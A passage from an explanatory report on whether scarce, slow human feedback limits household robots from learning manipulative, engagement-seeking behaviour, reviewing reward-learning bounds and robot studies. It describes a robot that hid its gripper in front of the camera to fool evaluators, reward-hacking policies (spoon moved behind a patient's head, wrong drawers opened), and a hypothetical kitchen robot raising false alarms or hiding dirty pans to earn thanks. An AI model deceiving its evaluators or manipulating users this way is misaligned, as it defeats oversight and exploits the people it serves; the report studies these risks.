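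Gao and colleagues got better gold scores, and a smaller gap between the proxy and gold scores, when they used more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times instead of once did not. At ten comparisons a day, one household would need more than six months to supply 2,000. Gao and colleagues measured that threshold on language models from 2022, and they found no simple rule for how the results depend on the amount of data.

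### A ceiling on what comparisons can teach

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived such a rule. They proved that, in a simplified model of training, the gain over the starting policy obeys

Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Δ is the gain, the average reward of the trained policy minus that of the starting policy. M is the number of comparisons in the training data. K is the KL budget, the largest average KL divergence from the starting policy that the developers allow. σ is the standard deviation of the reward across possible responses, unlike the σ in the detection formula, which measured how much single results vary for the same strategy. p is the probability that any given response is relevant to the situation. For example, a comparison between two remarks about the stove is of little use when the woman wants to talk about her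 sister.

In the model, each possible response has a fixed reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The starting policy does not depend on these rewards, so its average reward is μ. The developers don't know the rewards when they choose which pairs to compare.

The proof handles K and M separately. For K, it uses a standard inequality that limits how much an average can change when one probability distribution replaces another. For any positive number t, the inequality gives

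Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy that stays close to its starting point can't favour good responses strongly enough to gain more than this.

M limits the learner because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The learner has no data on any other response, so it can expect only μ from those. At best, it can pick the top response among the compared ones that suit the situation, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean on average, and a similar calculation gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) here. Both limits apply, so the ceiling is the smaller of the two.

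The logarithm appears because the best of many normal draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. On average, the best of 10 lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The table gives the ceiling for different amounts of data, in units of σ, when the developers set no tight limit on K. Each of the robot's ten daily signals counts as a full comparison, which is a generous assumption.

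| Comparisons | p = 1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (a month in one home) | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 3,650 (a year in one home) | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 300,000 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.5 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

If every comparison is relevant, the maximum gain from a billion comparisons is less than twice the maximum gain from 300. At p = 0.01, it is about three times as large. In this model, then, scarce feedback only weakly limits how much engagement a robot could gain, because the ceiling grows only with the square root of a logarithm.

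The last column qualifies this, because when pM is far below one, the ceiling is close to 2σ√(pM), which grows much faster with data. The robot then learns almost nothing from a month in one home, and pooled data makes a large difference. Scarce feedback is therefore a strong brake on manipulation when a household's feedback has little bearing on the robot's current situation, but a weak one when the household's evenings are much alike.

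Two learners may also differ little in how much engagement they gain but greatly in which strategies they have encountered. A rare strategy may appear often in data pooled from many homes, as it may in YouTube's logs, but never in one home's data. The ceiling limits how much engagement a robot can gain, but a household may care more about which remarks the robot has had a chance to learn.

Developers can lower the maximum gain by setting a small K. With K = 0.5, the gain can't exceed 1σ, whether the data come from one home or a million. That brake would still work with pooled data, but Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. If the kitchen robot went from one false alarm in a thousand openings to one in fourteen, the KL divergence would be only about 0.24, and the woman would certainly notice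 the difference.

### The test on language models

Aouad and colleagues also tested whether real language models follow the square root of the logarithm. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of a human judge. Theirs had 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and used a language model to generate 600 responses to each. They had the large reward model compare the responses in pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

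To measure the gain, they used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every reward model, they applied best-of-n sampling with different values of n and recorded the highest average score from the judge. This peak is the most the comparisons could deliver before further optimization stopped helping.

For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve, based on √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish between them. A curve based on √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. For the larger reward models, √(log M) fit better than log M. In either case, the gains grew slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the theoretical ceiling by only 37% when p = 1.

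The pattern also held with noisy labels. In one version, the judge chose at random, with better responses more likely to win, and about a third of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The fit was slightly looser, at about 95% to 96%. This matters for the kitchen robot because the woman's thanks are an unreliable guide to which remark she liked better. The proof also covers noisy choices and gives the same ceiling, but Aouad and colleagues suggest that a learner needs more comparisons before the noise averages out and its gains follow the predicted curve.

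### What the ceiling does not cover

This report applies the bound to engagement with household robots, which Aouad and colleagues did not do. Their reward stands for what people want, so a higher ceiling is good in their setting. But the proof works for any reward, and in the kitchen the comparisons show which remark earned more thanks. The ceiling then applies to engagement, and a higher one leaves more room for manipulation. It also does not distinguish engagement the robot earns by cleaning the worktops from engagement it earns by frightening the woman.

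The bound is also only an upper limit. Aouad and colleagues describe a learner that compares every pair in a fixed set of responses and comes reasonably close to the bound when data are plentiful. With 300 comparisons, it can rank 24 remarks completely. If all of them are relevant and the answers are free of noise, the top one will be about 1.9σ better than average, roughly half the upper limit. With a billion comparisons, it can rank nearly 45,000 remarks and gain about 4.2σ. A real robot would probably do worse, because it cannot choose which pairs the woman compares and she does not answer on request.

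The ceiling could be too low because it assumes that rewards are independent. Under that assumption, a learner can't use the success of a false alarm about the stove to predict the success of one about the front door. A language model would probably generalize from one to the other, and could then learn about remarks that nobody has compared.

The logarithm also depends on the assumption of a normal distribution. Aouad and colleagues checked the judge's scores for four prompts and found a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, which would make outstanding responses rarer than the model assumes. The gains at Bing had the opposite shape, with a few enormous successes. If doubling the size of a reward made it four times rarer in the tail, the best of N would grow with the square root of N. A billion comparisons would then allow a gain about 1,800 times as large as 300 do, and scarce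 feedback would be a powerful brake. The woman either thanks the robot for a remark or doesn't, so that reward can't have such a tail. Hours of conversation, used as the reward, might come closer.

The bound assumes that the starting policy contains no information about the reward, and this is the assumption that fits a modern robot worst. A pretrained language model may already favour remarks that people thank it for, and the bound doesn't limit engagement that comes from this existing tendency. Even in the experiment, the responses came from a model already trained to follow instructions, and Aouad and colleagues measured only the gain over its usual performance.

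A prior also changes how long the robot needs to detect an effect, because it determines which actions the robot tries. If the prior makes the robot as likely to raise a false alarm as to make a plain remark, the robot can learn in 13 days instead of 320 that a false alarm with an effect of 0.5 works.

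## Two robots that learned from people on the job

Two robots learned on the job before language models could supply them with general knowledge of human behaviour, so most of what they learned about people had to come from their own interactions. That makes them good test cases for whether scarce, slow feedback limits engagement-seeking manipulation. One was a maths tutor that spent about six weeks in each child's home. The other was a museum guide that learned from whoever walked into the gallery, with engagement as its reward.

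### A maths tutor in the home

*Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) describes a small tabletop robot called Kiwi that spent an average of 41 days in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven. It ran without an operator. Kiwi introduced itself as a space explorer who needed help getting home, and the child helped by playing maths games on a touchscreen, such as dragging moon rocks into a box. Each of the ten games had five levels of difficulty, and the robot gave a hint after a mistake.

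The robot used Q-learning, the method that Kasirzadeh and Evans used in their news simulation. It kept a table with one estimated value for every combination of game and difficulty, 50 in all, and updated an entry after each game. The reward was

R = c if the child made five mistakes or fewer, and −c otherwise

where c is the difficulty level, from 1 to 5. This favours the hardest level the child can manage. If she always gets through level 3, the robot earns 3 each time. Level 5 pays better only if she gets through it in more than 80% of attempts. Attention and time spent do not appear in the formula.

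A second table, with 40 entries, covered the choice among four levels of hint in each game, from a general reminder to something close to the answer. Here the reward was

R = 5 − f/(m + h + 1)

with f for how explicit the hint was, m for the child's mistakes and h for her requests for help. After more than five mistakes, the 5 became a 0. Clabaugh and colleagues wanted the robot to give as little help as possible without penalizing children heavily for asking. But dividing by the number of mistakes has a side effect. With the most explicit hint, the robot earns 3 after one mistake and about 4.3 after five, so it does slightly better when the child keeps getting things wrong. There is no sign that Kiwi exploited this, and with four hints to choose from it had few ways to try. A more capable tutor might have found one.

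The average child played about 300 games, or six for each entry in the difficulty table. The robot's choice of difficulty began to settle only after more than 100 games. One child played only 129 games, and the robot's reward still varied by 2.6 points, on a scale from −5 to 5, over the second half of them. The hints settled sooner, after 25 to 50 mistakes and requests for help.

Even Kiwi started with estimates of how well a child would do at the games. Clabaugh and colleagues got these from a model they had built with data from 31 other preschool children, none of them autistic, who had each spent one session with an earlier robot tutor.

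The evidence is fairly weak for Clabaugh and colleagues' conclusion that the robot adapted to nearly every child. They cite its average reward, which levelled off and matched the children's maths scores from before the study. But an average levels off as games accumulate even if the policy never improves, and the robot gets more reward from a child who is good at maths under any policy. No child had a robot that picked levels at random, which would have been the natural comparison. The children gained about seven points on each of two standard maths tests, but they were all in full-time education and therapy at the time. The child with 129 games gained 15 and 12 points, although the robot never settled on a level for that child.

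Robots in shorter studies had even less to learn from. Clabaugh and colleagues describe a robot by Castellano and colleagues that trained on a 15-minute interaction and adapted no better than one that chose its empathetic responses at random. A tutor by Gordon and colleagues adapted in an average of three sessions out of seven. A robot by Conn and colleagues adapted quickly, but it had only three behaviours to choose from.

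### What an engagement reward might have taught it

Video of seven of the children shows they were engaged about 65% of the time. Clabaugh and colleagues found no trend from session to session. However, when Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues divided each child's recordings into tenths, they found that engagement fell for all seven over the month (*Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions for Children*, 2020). One child's engagement fell from 82% in the first tenth to 19% in the last.

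Slow learning may have been part of the problem, since a robot that learns from one person has to make its mistakes with that person. Children who needed easier games were less engaged, and Clabaugh and colleagues suspect this was because the robot gave them many games that were too hard before it settled on a difficulty level.

The recordings also contain a strategy that a robot rewarded for engagement might have found. Children were engaged about 70% of the time if the robot had spoken in the past minute, but less than 50% of the time if it had been silent for longer. A rise from 50% to 70% is an effect size of about 0.4, which takes roughly 100 observations of each condition to detect by the rule of thumb for A/B tests. The average child played enough games to provide them. Engagement may explain some of the speech, because Kiwi spoke when a child made a mistake or asked for help, which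 a child does while playing. But if talking does hold a child's attention this well, six weeks in one home would have been long enough for the robot to learn to talk more. Constant chatter is a nuisance rather than manipulation, but the robot could learn an equally effective manipulative remark from the same amount of data.

### A museum guide that learned to keep visitors

Lindsey is a wheeled robot that gives tours of the archaeology gallery at The Collection, a museum in Lincoln, England. Visitors choose one of four tours on its screen and can leave at any time. Over an earlier 103 days, it gave more than 2,300 tours, and visitors stayed to the end in only about 18% of them. In *Learning on the Job*, Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) let the robot try to improve on this by learning from visitors' engagement.

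Until then Lindsey had shown the exhibits in a fixed order and asked visitors at each one whether they wanted to hear more. Under the new policy, the robot chose the order and decided whether to give the longer description. The policy had 11 actions, including going to each of up to six exhibits, describing one, saying more about it and ending the tour.

A neural network scored engagement from the robot's camera about once a second, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software averaged these scores over each action and sorted the average into low, medium or high. The reward was a random number from the corresponding third of the scale. Each action produced a single reward, however long it took.

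The learning algorithm, called UCBVI, keeps count of what happened after each action in each situation. Before every tour it works backwards from the last step and gives each action a value:

Q(s, a) = r(s) + b(s, a) + the expected value of the next situation

Here r is the reward, and b is a bonus for actions the robot has rarely tried:

b = √[(1 + k/20)/N]

N is the number of times the robot has taken that action in that situation, and k is the number of steps left. With 20 steps left, the bonus is about 1.4 after one try and 0.1 after 200. A single action can earn at most 1, so the robot is strongly drawn to an action it has tried only once, until it has tried that action more often. Del Duchetto and Hanheide started the counts with thousands of tours from the old policy, so the familiar route had almost no bonus and the robot soon left it. Their version favours barely tested actions over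 ones the robot has never taken, so it did not try everything at once.

Lindsey learned for eight weeks from December 2021, then went back to its old policy for two weeks as a check. In the learning weeks, visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour and the rate of completed tours rose by over 30%. Both figures returned to about their old levels in the check weeks. By then, the robot had tried only about 13% of the possible combinations of situation and action. It had learned to give the longer description mostly at the start of a tour, and later only if visitors seemed at least moderately engaged.

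The check weeks make it less likely that the gain came from people's eagerness to get out after lockdown, but the check period was short. If completion rose by 30% from about 18%, the effect size is roughly 0.13, and detecting an effect that small reliably takes about 900 tours under each policy. At the earlier rate of 22 tours a day, five days a week, the learning period would have included that many tours, but the check period only about 220. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the comparison with tours from before the pandemic.

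It is also unclear how much of the gain came from learning. Unlike the old policy, the new one varied the order and didn't ask visitors what they wanted. A robot that chose among the new options at random might have done as well, but Del Duchetto and Hanheide did not test one. Skipping the longer descriptions late in the tour would also let visitors see more exhibits in the same time.

### Was this Goodhart's law?

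The engagement that Lindsey's camera detected fell while the robot was learning to keep visitors for more of the tour. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks may have interfered with the engagement model. This is plausible, but detected engagement was higher in the check weeks that followed, so masks can explain the drop only if visitors wore them less by then.

Another explanation is that the robot was maximizing its reward as designed. Every action had a positive reward, so a longer tour could produce a higher total even if visitors were less attentive on average. For example, five actions at 0.6 add up to 3, while eight actions at 0.5 add up to 4. Del Duchetto and Hanheide point out that their reward favours longer tours. A policy that maximizes this total will favour keeping a bored visitor on the tour over letting the visitor leave.

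This differs from the usual pattern of Goodhart's law, because average engagement fell while tour completion, which the researchers hoped to improve, rose. Some visitors may have stayed because the tour was better, and others out of politeness. The study reports no measure of what they learned or whether they were glad they stayed, so it cannot show whether Goodhart's law was at work.

The clearest drawback for visitors was that they no longer chose whether to hear more. The researchers had given the algorithm that decision, so it did not discover the tactic itself, and probably few visitors would have objected. But it shows how a system can increase engagement by taking a small choice away from people, and why counts of completed tours would not measure whether they minded.

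Kiwi spent weeks with each child but had little data, and its reward was unrelated to engagement. Lindsey was rewarded for engagement and pooled data from every visitor, so whatever kept one day's visitors in the gallery would shape the next day's tours. But most visitors took only one tour, which is too short to make anyone dependent on the robot. A home robot that pooled data across households would have both Lindsey's supply of data and Kiwi's weeks of access to one person.

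### Thousands of readings, few observations

Designers like cameras because people tire of giving feedback. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, report that human teachers reward a robot less often as training goes on and give more praise than criticism. Their survey includes many robots that learn from reactions people show without being asked. One robot, by Weber and colleagues, told jokes and used the listener's laughs and smiles as its reward.

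*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) likens methods that train a system on live human feedback to recommenders, because both take their reward from how people react at that moment. If the system has changed a person's state of mind, the reward comes from the person in that changed state.

How much a stream of camera readings is worth depends on how alike they are. Suppose any two readings during the same action have a correlation of ρ. Then m readings carry as much information about the average response to that action as

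m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 60 readings from a one-minute description are worth about two, and 600 readings would still be worth about two, because a visitor's tiredness or fondness for Roman pottery affects them all alike.

The recordings of Kiwi show how strongly such readings are correlated. Jain and colleagues had about three hours of data per child, or nearly 11,000 seconds. A typical spell of engagement lasted 11 seconds and a typical lapse lasted four, so each child switched from attention to inattention and back at most about 700 times. The number is probably much lower, because some spells lasted far longer. Most of those switches were also unrelated to what the robot had just done.

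In the kitchen, averaging a minute of readings would be only modestly better than using a single glance. With ρ at 0.5, it would halve the variance, so the robot would need about half as many conversations to compare two remarks. If the woman comments on only one remark in ten, getting a result from every conversation helps the robot far more.

A robot can learn what engagement looks like from people outside its own household. Jain and colleagues trained models on some of the children and tested them on the others. The models ranked engaged moments above disengaged ones about 90% of the time, and training on six children instead of one added only about 3%. A model trained on the first tenth of a child's own data reached 77%. The models were worse at detecting disengagement, and those trained on other children missed 39% of disengaged moments. A robot that learned from such scores would therefore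 be learning to raise a flawed measure of engagement.

Jain and colleagues also worked out a rule for winning back a child's attention. The robot would act whenever the estimated probability of engagement averaged below 0.35 for three seconds. On their recordings, this rule would have caught 73% of long lapses but also interrupted 15% of the periods when the child was engaged. *When Should Robots Intervene?* describes such rules as a common way to use engagement estimates. Scarce and slow feedback does not hold these rules back, because the robot follows a strategy supplied by a programmer instead of having to discover one.

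### What was on the menu

Kiwi could change how hard a game was and how explicit a hint was, and Lindsey could rearrange and lengthen a tour. People had designed every option in advance, so neither robot could have raised a false stove alarm. The closest Lindsey could come to manipulation was perhaps to save the most popular exhibit for last. Neither robot became manipulative, but this is weak evidence that scarce and slow feedback curbs manipulation, because their few, harmless options would have had the same effect even with unlimited data.

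Learning is also easier when a robot has few actions to choose from, at least when the actions differ greatly in their effects. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot by Chiang and colleagues that learned how to interrupt a person who was reading. It could wave, shake its head, approach, move around, make a sound or call the person's name. After two hours of interaction with each user, it had settled on a separate policy for getting that person's attention.

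When the options are more alike, even hundreds of interactions may not help. The mall robot that Song and colleagues studied used Thompson sampling to choose among six speaking styles. This method keeps a range of plausible success rates for each style, draws one value at random from each range and uses the style with the highest draw. The researchers also had the robot use all six styles equally often. The table gives the overall share of successful conversations under each proxy.

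| Proxy | Learning robot | Equal use of all styles |
|---|---|---|
| High rating from the visitor | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| Thanks or a farewell at the end | 35.8% | 36.9% |
| At least two turns | 57.0% | 57.8% |

The learning robot did no better under any of the three. Song and colleagues consider the comparison unfair, because the learning robot worked mainly on weekdays and the other mainly on holidays, when the visitors were different. Even so, the data show how a learner can drop an option after a bad start. With thanks or a farewell as the proxy, the fast, wordy style failed in all of its first five trials, and the robot used it only three more times, without success. When the robot used all styles equally, that style succeeded in 47% of conversations. The different visitors probably explain much of this gap, but a robot that has nearly stopped using a style gets little data on whether it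 would work on other people. Early failures could lead a robot to drop a manipulative remark in the same way.

Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that robots that adapt to people will also change what those people want, and might make them more predictable to serve the robot's objective. They ran no experiment, but they cite evidence that people follow instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet. If a physical robot has more influence than a screen, effect sizes measured on Facebook may underestimate the influence of a household robot.

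### Learning more from less

A robot can learn a lot from little feedback if it can relate each comment to things it already knows. Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, built a system that predicts whether a person wants a robot to do a household task now, do it later, remind them about it or leave it alone. The language model GPT-4 first rates the task on general concepts, such as how fragile the objects are or how mundane the chore is. A smaller model then learns from one person's feedback which concepts matter to that person.

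Patel and Chernova interviewed five older adults, covering 74 to 85 tasks with each. Agreement among the five was low, so a single policy would have suited them badly. With 40 samples of feedback from one person, the system predicted that person's preferences 16% more accurately than GPT-4 did alone. The kitchen robot would collect 40 remarks in about a week.

These 40 samples were more informative than a "thank you". Each person stated the right choice and often gave a reason, for example that the robot should never touch the stove because of the risk of fire. The tests also used interview answers, and no robot was working in the home. But the same approach could generalize from cruder signals, such as a few thank-yous for safety warnings. The robot would then rely on its prior for much of what Lindsey learned from data.

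Recent trials in homes have seldom let robots learn this way. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) notes that repeated contact lets a robot build an increasingly precise picture of its user, but that open-ended household life remains hard to represent reliably. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), a robot gave families reminders for about four days, following a plan made beforehand for each family. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes robot arms that did learn, but from carers who showed them tasks over up to three visits to a test home at Georgia Tech. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), robots spent about a week with families while an experimenter read the logs every night and updated each robot's information by hand.

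## Few human judgements and a strong optimizer

Kiwi, Lindsey and the mall robot could only practise on real people, so little feedback also meant little practice. Developers can remove this limit by collecting a few hundred human judgements, fitting a reward model to them, and training a policy against that model for as long as they are willing to pay for computing. The policy is then strongly optimized despite very little human feedback.

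### An hour of judgements, 70 hours of practice

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this works for simulated robots and Atari games. Their learners never saw the game score or any other built-in reward. Training was a loop of three processes that ran at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
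2. Software takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour, and a person picks the better clip in each pair.
3. Software refits the reward model to all the judgements collected so far.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a score. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two clips, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

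P = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

If the model scores one clip a point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the higher-scoring clip. Fitting the model means finding scores that make the person's actual choices as likely as possible. Once fitted, it can score clips nobody has watched, so the policy can keep training while the person does something else.

With 700 judgements per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 judgements each, and the results were mixed. According to the longer version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the Atari policies trained for 50 million steps, or about 9,000 steps per judgement. The computing took about a day and cost about $25, less than the judgements would have cost at the US minimum wage.

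The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no built-in reward. This took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adds that the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime. Each judgement compared two 1.5-second clips, so the person saw about 45 minutes of that experience.

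The kitchen robot hears 900 remarks in six months. These are less informative than the backflip judgements, because the software chose pairs of clips on which its reward models disagreed. Even so, one household can supply roughly as much feedback as this method needs. It can't supply the 70 hours of practice. A simulator for backflips only has to get the physics right, but a robot practising remarks about the stove needs a simulated person to hear them.

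Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the judgements at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The early judgements covered only a beginner's clumsy play, and the policy later reached situations that nobody had judged. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

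### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's post also describes a robot that learned to fool its evaluators. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. This counts as manipulation because the evaluators would have rejected the trick if they had seen through it. Training reinforced whatever movements people approved of, so the robot could learn the trick without any intent to deceive.

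OpenAI gives no label count for this robot, so the case doesn't show that scarce feedback caused the trick. More judgements from the same camera would probably have reinforced it, because each fake grasp looked real to the evaluators. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. The same problem arises in a household when the woman can't see what the robot did. If she judges the kitchen from her armchair, she will thank the robot as much for hiding the dirty pans as for washing them.

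### Reward models that pick up the wrong feature

Scarce judgements can also make the reward model worse. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on simulated tasks, including two in which a care robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on a patient's arm. A computer labelled the comparisons using the true reward, so the labels contained no human error. The researchers then fitted a reward model and trained a policy against it for a million steps. Accuracy in the table is the share of new comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly.

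| Comparisons | Feeding: accuracy | Feeding: success | Scratching: accuracy | Scratching: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 91.8% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 92.8% | 1.3% |
| Policy trained on the true reward | – | 99.0% | – | 97.0% |

In the feeding examples, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further back rather than being close to the mouth. Both rules favor the same movements until the spoon reaches the mouth. A policy trained to maximize the model's reward moved the spoon past the mouth, toward the back of the patient's head. With the largest data set, the reward model gave the policy trained against it a score of 277, compared with 124 for a policy that fed the patient properly.

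More data greatly improved feeding but barely improved scratching, so scarcity is only one cause of a bad proxy. The data sets were also less varied than their sizes suggest, since the 780 comparisons paired up just 40 recorded runs and the 52,326 came from 324. Scratching improved sharply when Tien and colleagues gave the reward model a ready-made signal for whether the robot had scratched the itch. Patel and Chernova's system gets a similar advantage from the concepts GPT-4 supplies.

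The reward model's inputs also matter. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward, with the same limited view, succeeded 99% of the time. In the kitchen, a reward model that records the woman's thanks but not her worry is also missing information it needs.

Suppose she thanks the robot for six safety warnings, each about a pan that was actually boiling over or a tap that was actually running. A reward model fitted to these remarks may learn that any mention of danger earns thanks. A policy trained against this model could then start raising false alarms without ever trying one on her first.

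Most of the failures in these experiments, however, scored well with the reward model but would not have fooled people. A patient would object to a spoon behind the head, and the woman would soon complain about constant alarms. A reward model fitted to scarce data is more likely to produce a robot that is obviously wrong than one that manipulates people well.

Tien and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked. They penalized the policy for straying from the situations in the training data, as estimated by a second network, but the policy exploited that network too and performance got worse. They also collected new comparisons during training. The second failure fits poorly with Christiano and colleagues' advice to keep asking people, although Tien and colleagues call their test preliminary.

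### The same judgements under gentle and hard search

A robot can also optimize a reward model without training, by searching for the action that the model scores highest. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how the strength of this search affects a simulated arm that opens a drawer. The arm starts from a policy copied from demonstrations. At each step, a planner makes 256 random variations of that policy's plan, scores each one with the reward model, takes a weighted average of them, and carries out the first action of the result. A gentle search gives every plan some influence on the average, while a hard search gives nearly all the weight to the plans with the top scores.

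One of the researchers supplied 300 judgements without knowing the true scores of the clips. With a reward model fitted to these judgements, the arm opened the drawer in 20 of 20 runs under gentle search but in none under hard search, where it pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. The copied policy had opened the drawer every time without a reward model. Hard search with the true reward also opened it every time and scored higher than the copied policy, so the fault was in the reward model.

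Yet this reward model had predicted 97% of new judgements correctly, more than any other model Bakshi and Bose trained. The trouble seems to have come from 55 pairs that the researcher could not tell apart. When they filled in the true order for all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs. A planner has to choose between nearly identical plans, and the judgements gave it no guidance on those.

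More labels helped, but not on every task. With 500 computer-generated labels, hard search opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs, and with 2,000 it did better than gentle search. In a second task, sliding a plate, 2,000 labels were too few to make hard search safe. In a third, opening a window, search helped with any number of labels. All of these tasks were simulated, and the two researchers provided the human judgements for the arm themselves.

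Bakshi and Bose also proved why harder search is riskier. For any way of weighting the plans,

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ · s

Here σ is the spread of the reward model's errors across the plans, and s measures how unevenly the planner weights them. If the planner divides the weight equally among the best k of N plans, s = √(N/k − 1). The error in the predicted gain is the average, over all plans, of each plan's extra weight times the reward model's error on that plan, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can't exceed σs.

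If the planner averages the better half of 256 plans, s is 1. If it takes only the top plan, s is about 16. With normally distributed scores, the predicted gain rises from about 0.8 to 2.8 standard deviations. Taking only the top plan therefore makes the predicted gain about 3.5 times as large, but the possible error 16 times as large. Scarce labels increase the risk further by raising σ. For a simple linear reward model, Bakshi and Bose show that the number of labels needed also grows as the plans vary more widely relative to the labelled clips.

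The kitchen robot could search in this way by drafting 16 remarks and speaking the one with the highest score, which would take no extra feedback from the woman. Bakshi and Bose tested the equivalent for arm movements. With a reward model fitted to 500 comparisons, picking the highest-scoring of 16 or more actions did worse than picking one at random. With 2,000 comparisons, it did better than random however many actions there were to choose from.

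Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a related problem on a physical robot arm. They used a general-purpose reward model, so scarce labels were not the cause. They trained a policy in simulation to open the middle of several drawers. Training against the reward model raised the success rate on the real arm from 10.8% to 17.5%. A developer who checked only that rate would have missed that the arm also opened the wrong drawer more often, in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3%. Training on actual task completion raised the success rate to 20%, and the arm opened the wrong drawer in 10% of trials.

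Opening the wrong drawer became more common because it looked like progress and scored far above the typical failure. It didn't have to score higher than success to spread, which fits Reflection AI's formula for how behaviours become more common.

### How much a safe proxy has to convey

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer must provide before a very capable agent can safely optimize a proxy. In their model, the designer has a true reward for every possible outcome. The agent receives a proxy based on limited information about those rewards, learns exactly how its environment works, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. By their Theorem 1, the true reward can stay above a safety threshold V only if the proxy carries at least

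(1/p) · D(V ‖ v)

bits of information about the designer's wishes. Here v is roughly the true reward that results from optimizing a proxy unrelated to those wishes. D(V ‖ v) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. To find p, take the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. p is the highest such chance for any outcome.

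A special case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose the outcomes are divided at random into 1/p groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one group. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to identify a safe outcome in every group. If the rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help identify a safe outcome in another, so the amounts of information needed for each group add up.

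For illustration, let V be 0.5 and v be 0.01, which makes D about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs 2.3 million bits. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, and so does a remark that is either thanks or a complaint. At 1,800 remarks a year, the woman would need almost 1,300 years to provide 2.3 million bits.

The bound depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent. As with the bound of Aouad and colleagues, this assumption is unrealistic for a home, where a single complaint can rule out many outcomes. Theorem 2 partly relaxes it by letting outcomes within a known group share a reward, while different groups remain independent. The formula stays the same, but p becomes the chance of reaching a group. If the agent can always reach some particular group, p is 1 and the bound drops to 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalization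 is unlikely to help this much, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together.

The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance, that reward depends only on outcomes, and that the designer's wishes are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can reach. It further assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the proxy, which requires far more ability than a kitchen robot has. The result therefore describes what happens to a poorly specified proxy as the optimizer becomes extremely strong.

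### When a little optimization helps

Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 3 covers a weak optimizer. The agent now chooses a mix of policies, P, that maximizes

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is an even mix of the policies that would be best for an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. λ is the optimization pressure, and a small λ keeps the agent close to P₀. According to the theorem, no matter how few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some positive λ give a better result than not optimizing.

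The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus random noise, where η can be tiny. As λ rises from zero, the true reward initially increases at a rate of η times the average variance in true reward among the starting policies. This rate is positive as long as some of those policies are sometimes better than others. The rewards don't have to be independent, but the noise must be unrelated to the true reward. The gripper's evaluators made a different kind of error, because the camera angle consistently favoured fake grasps.

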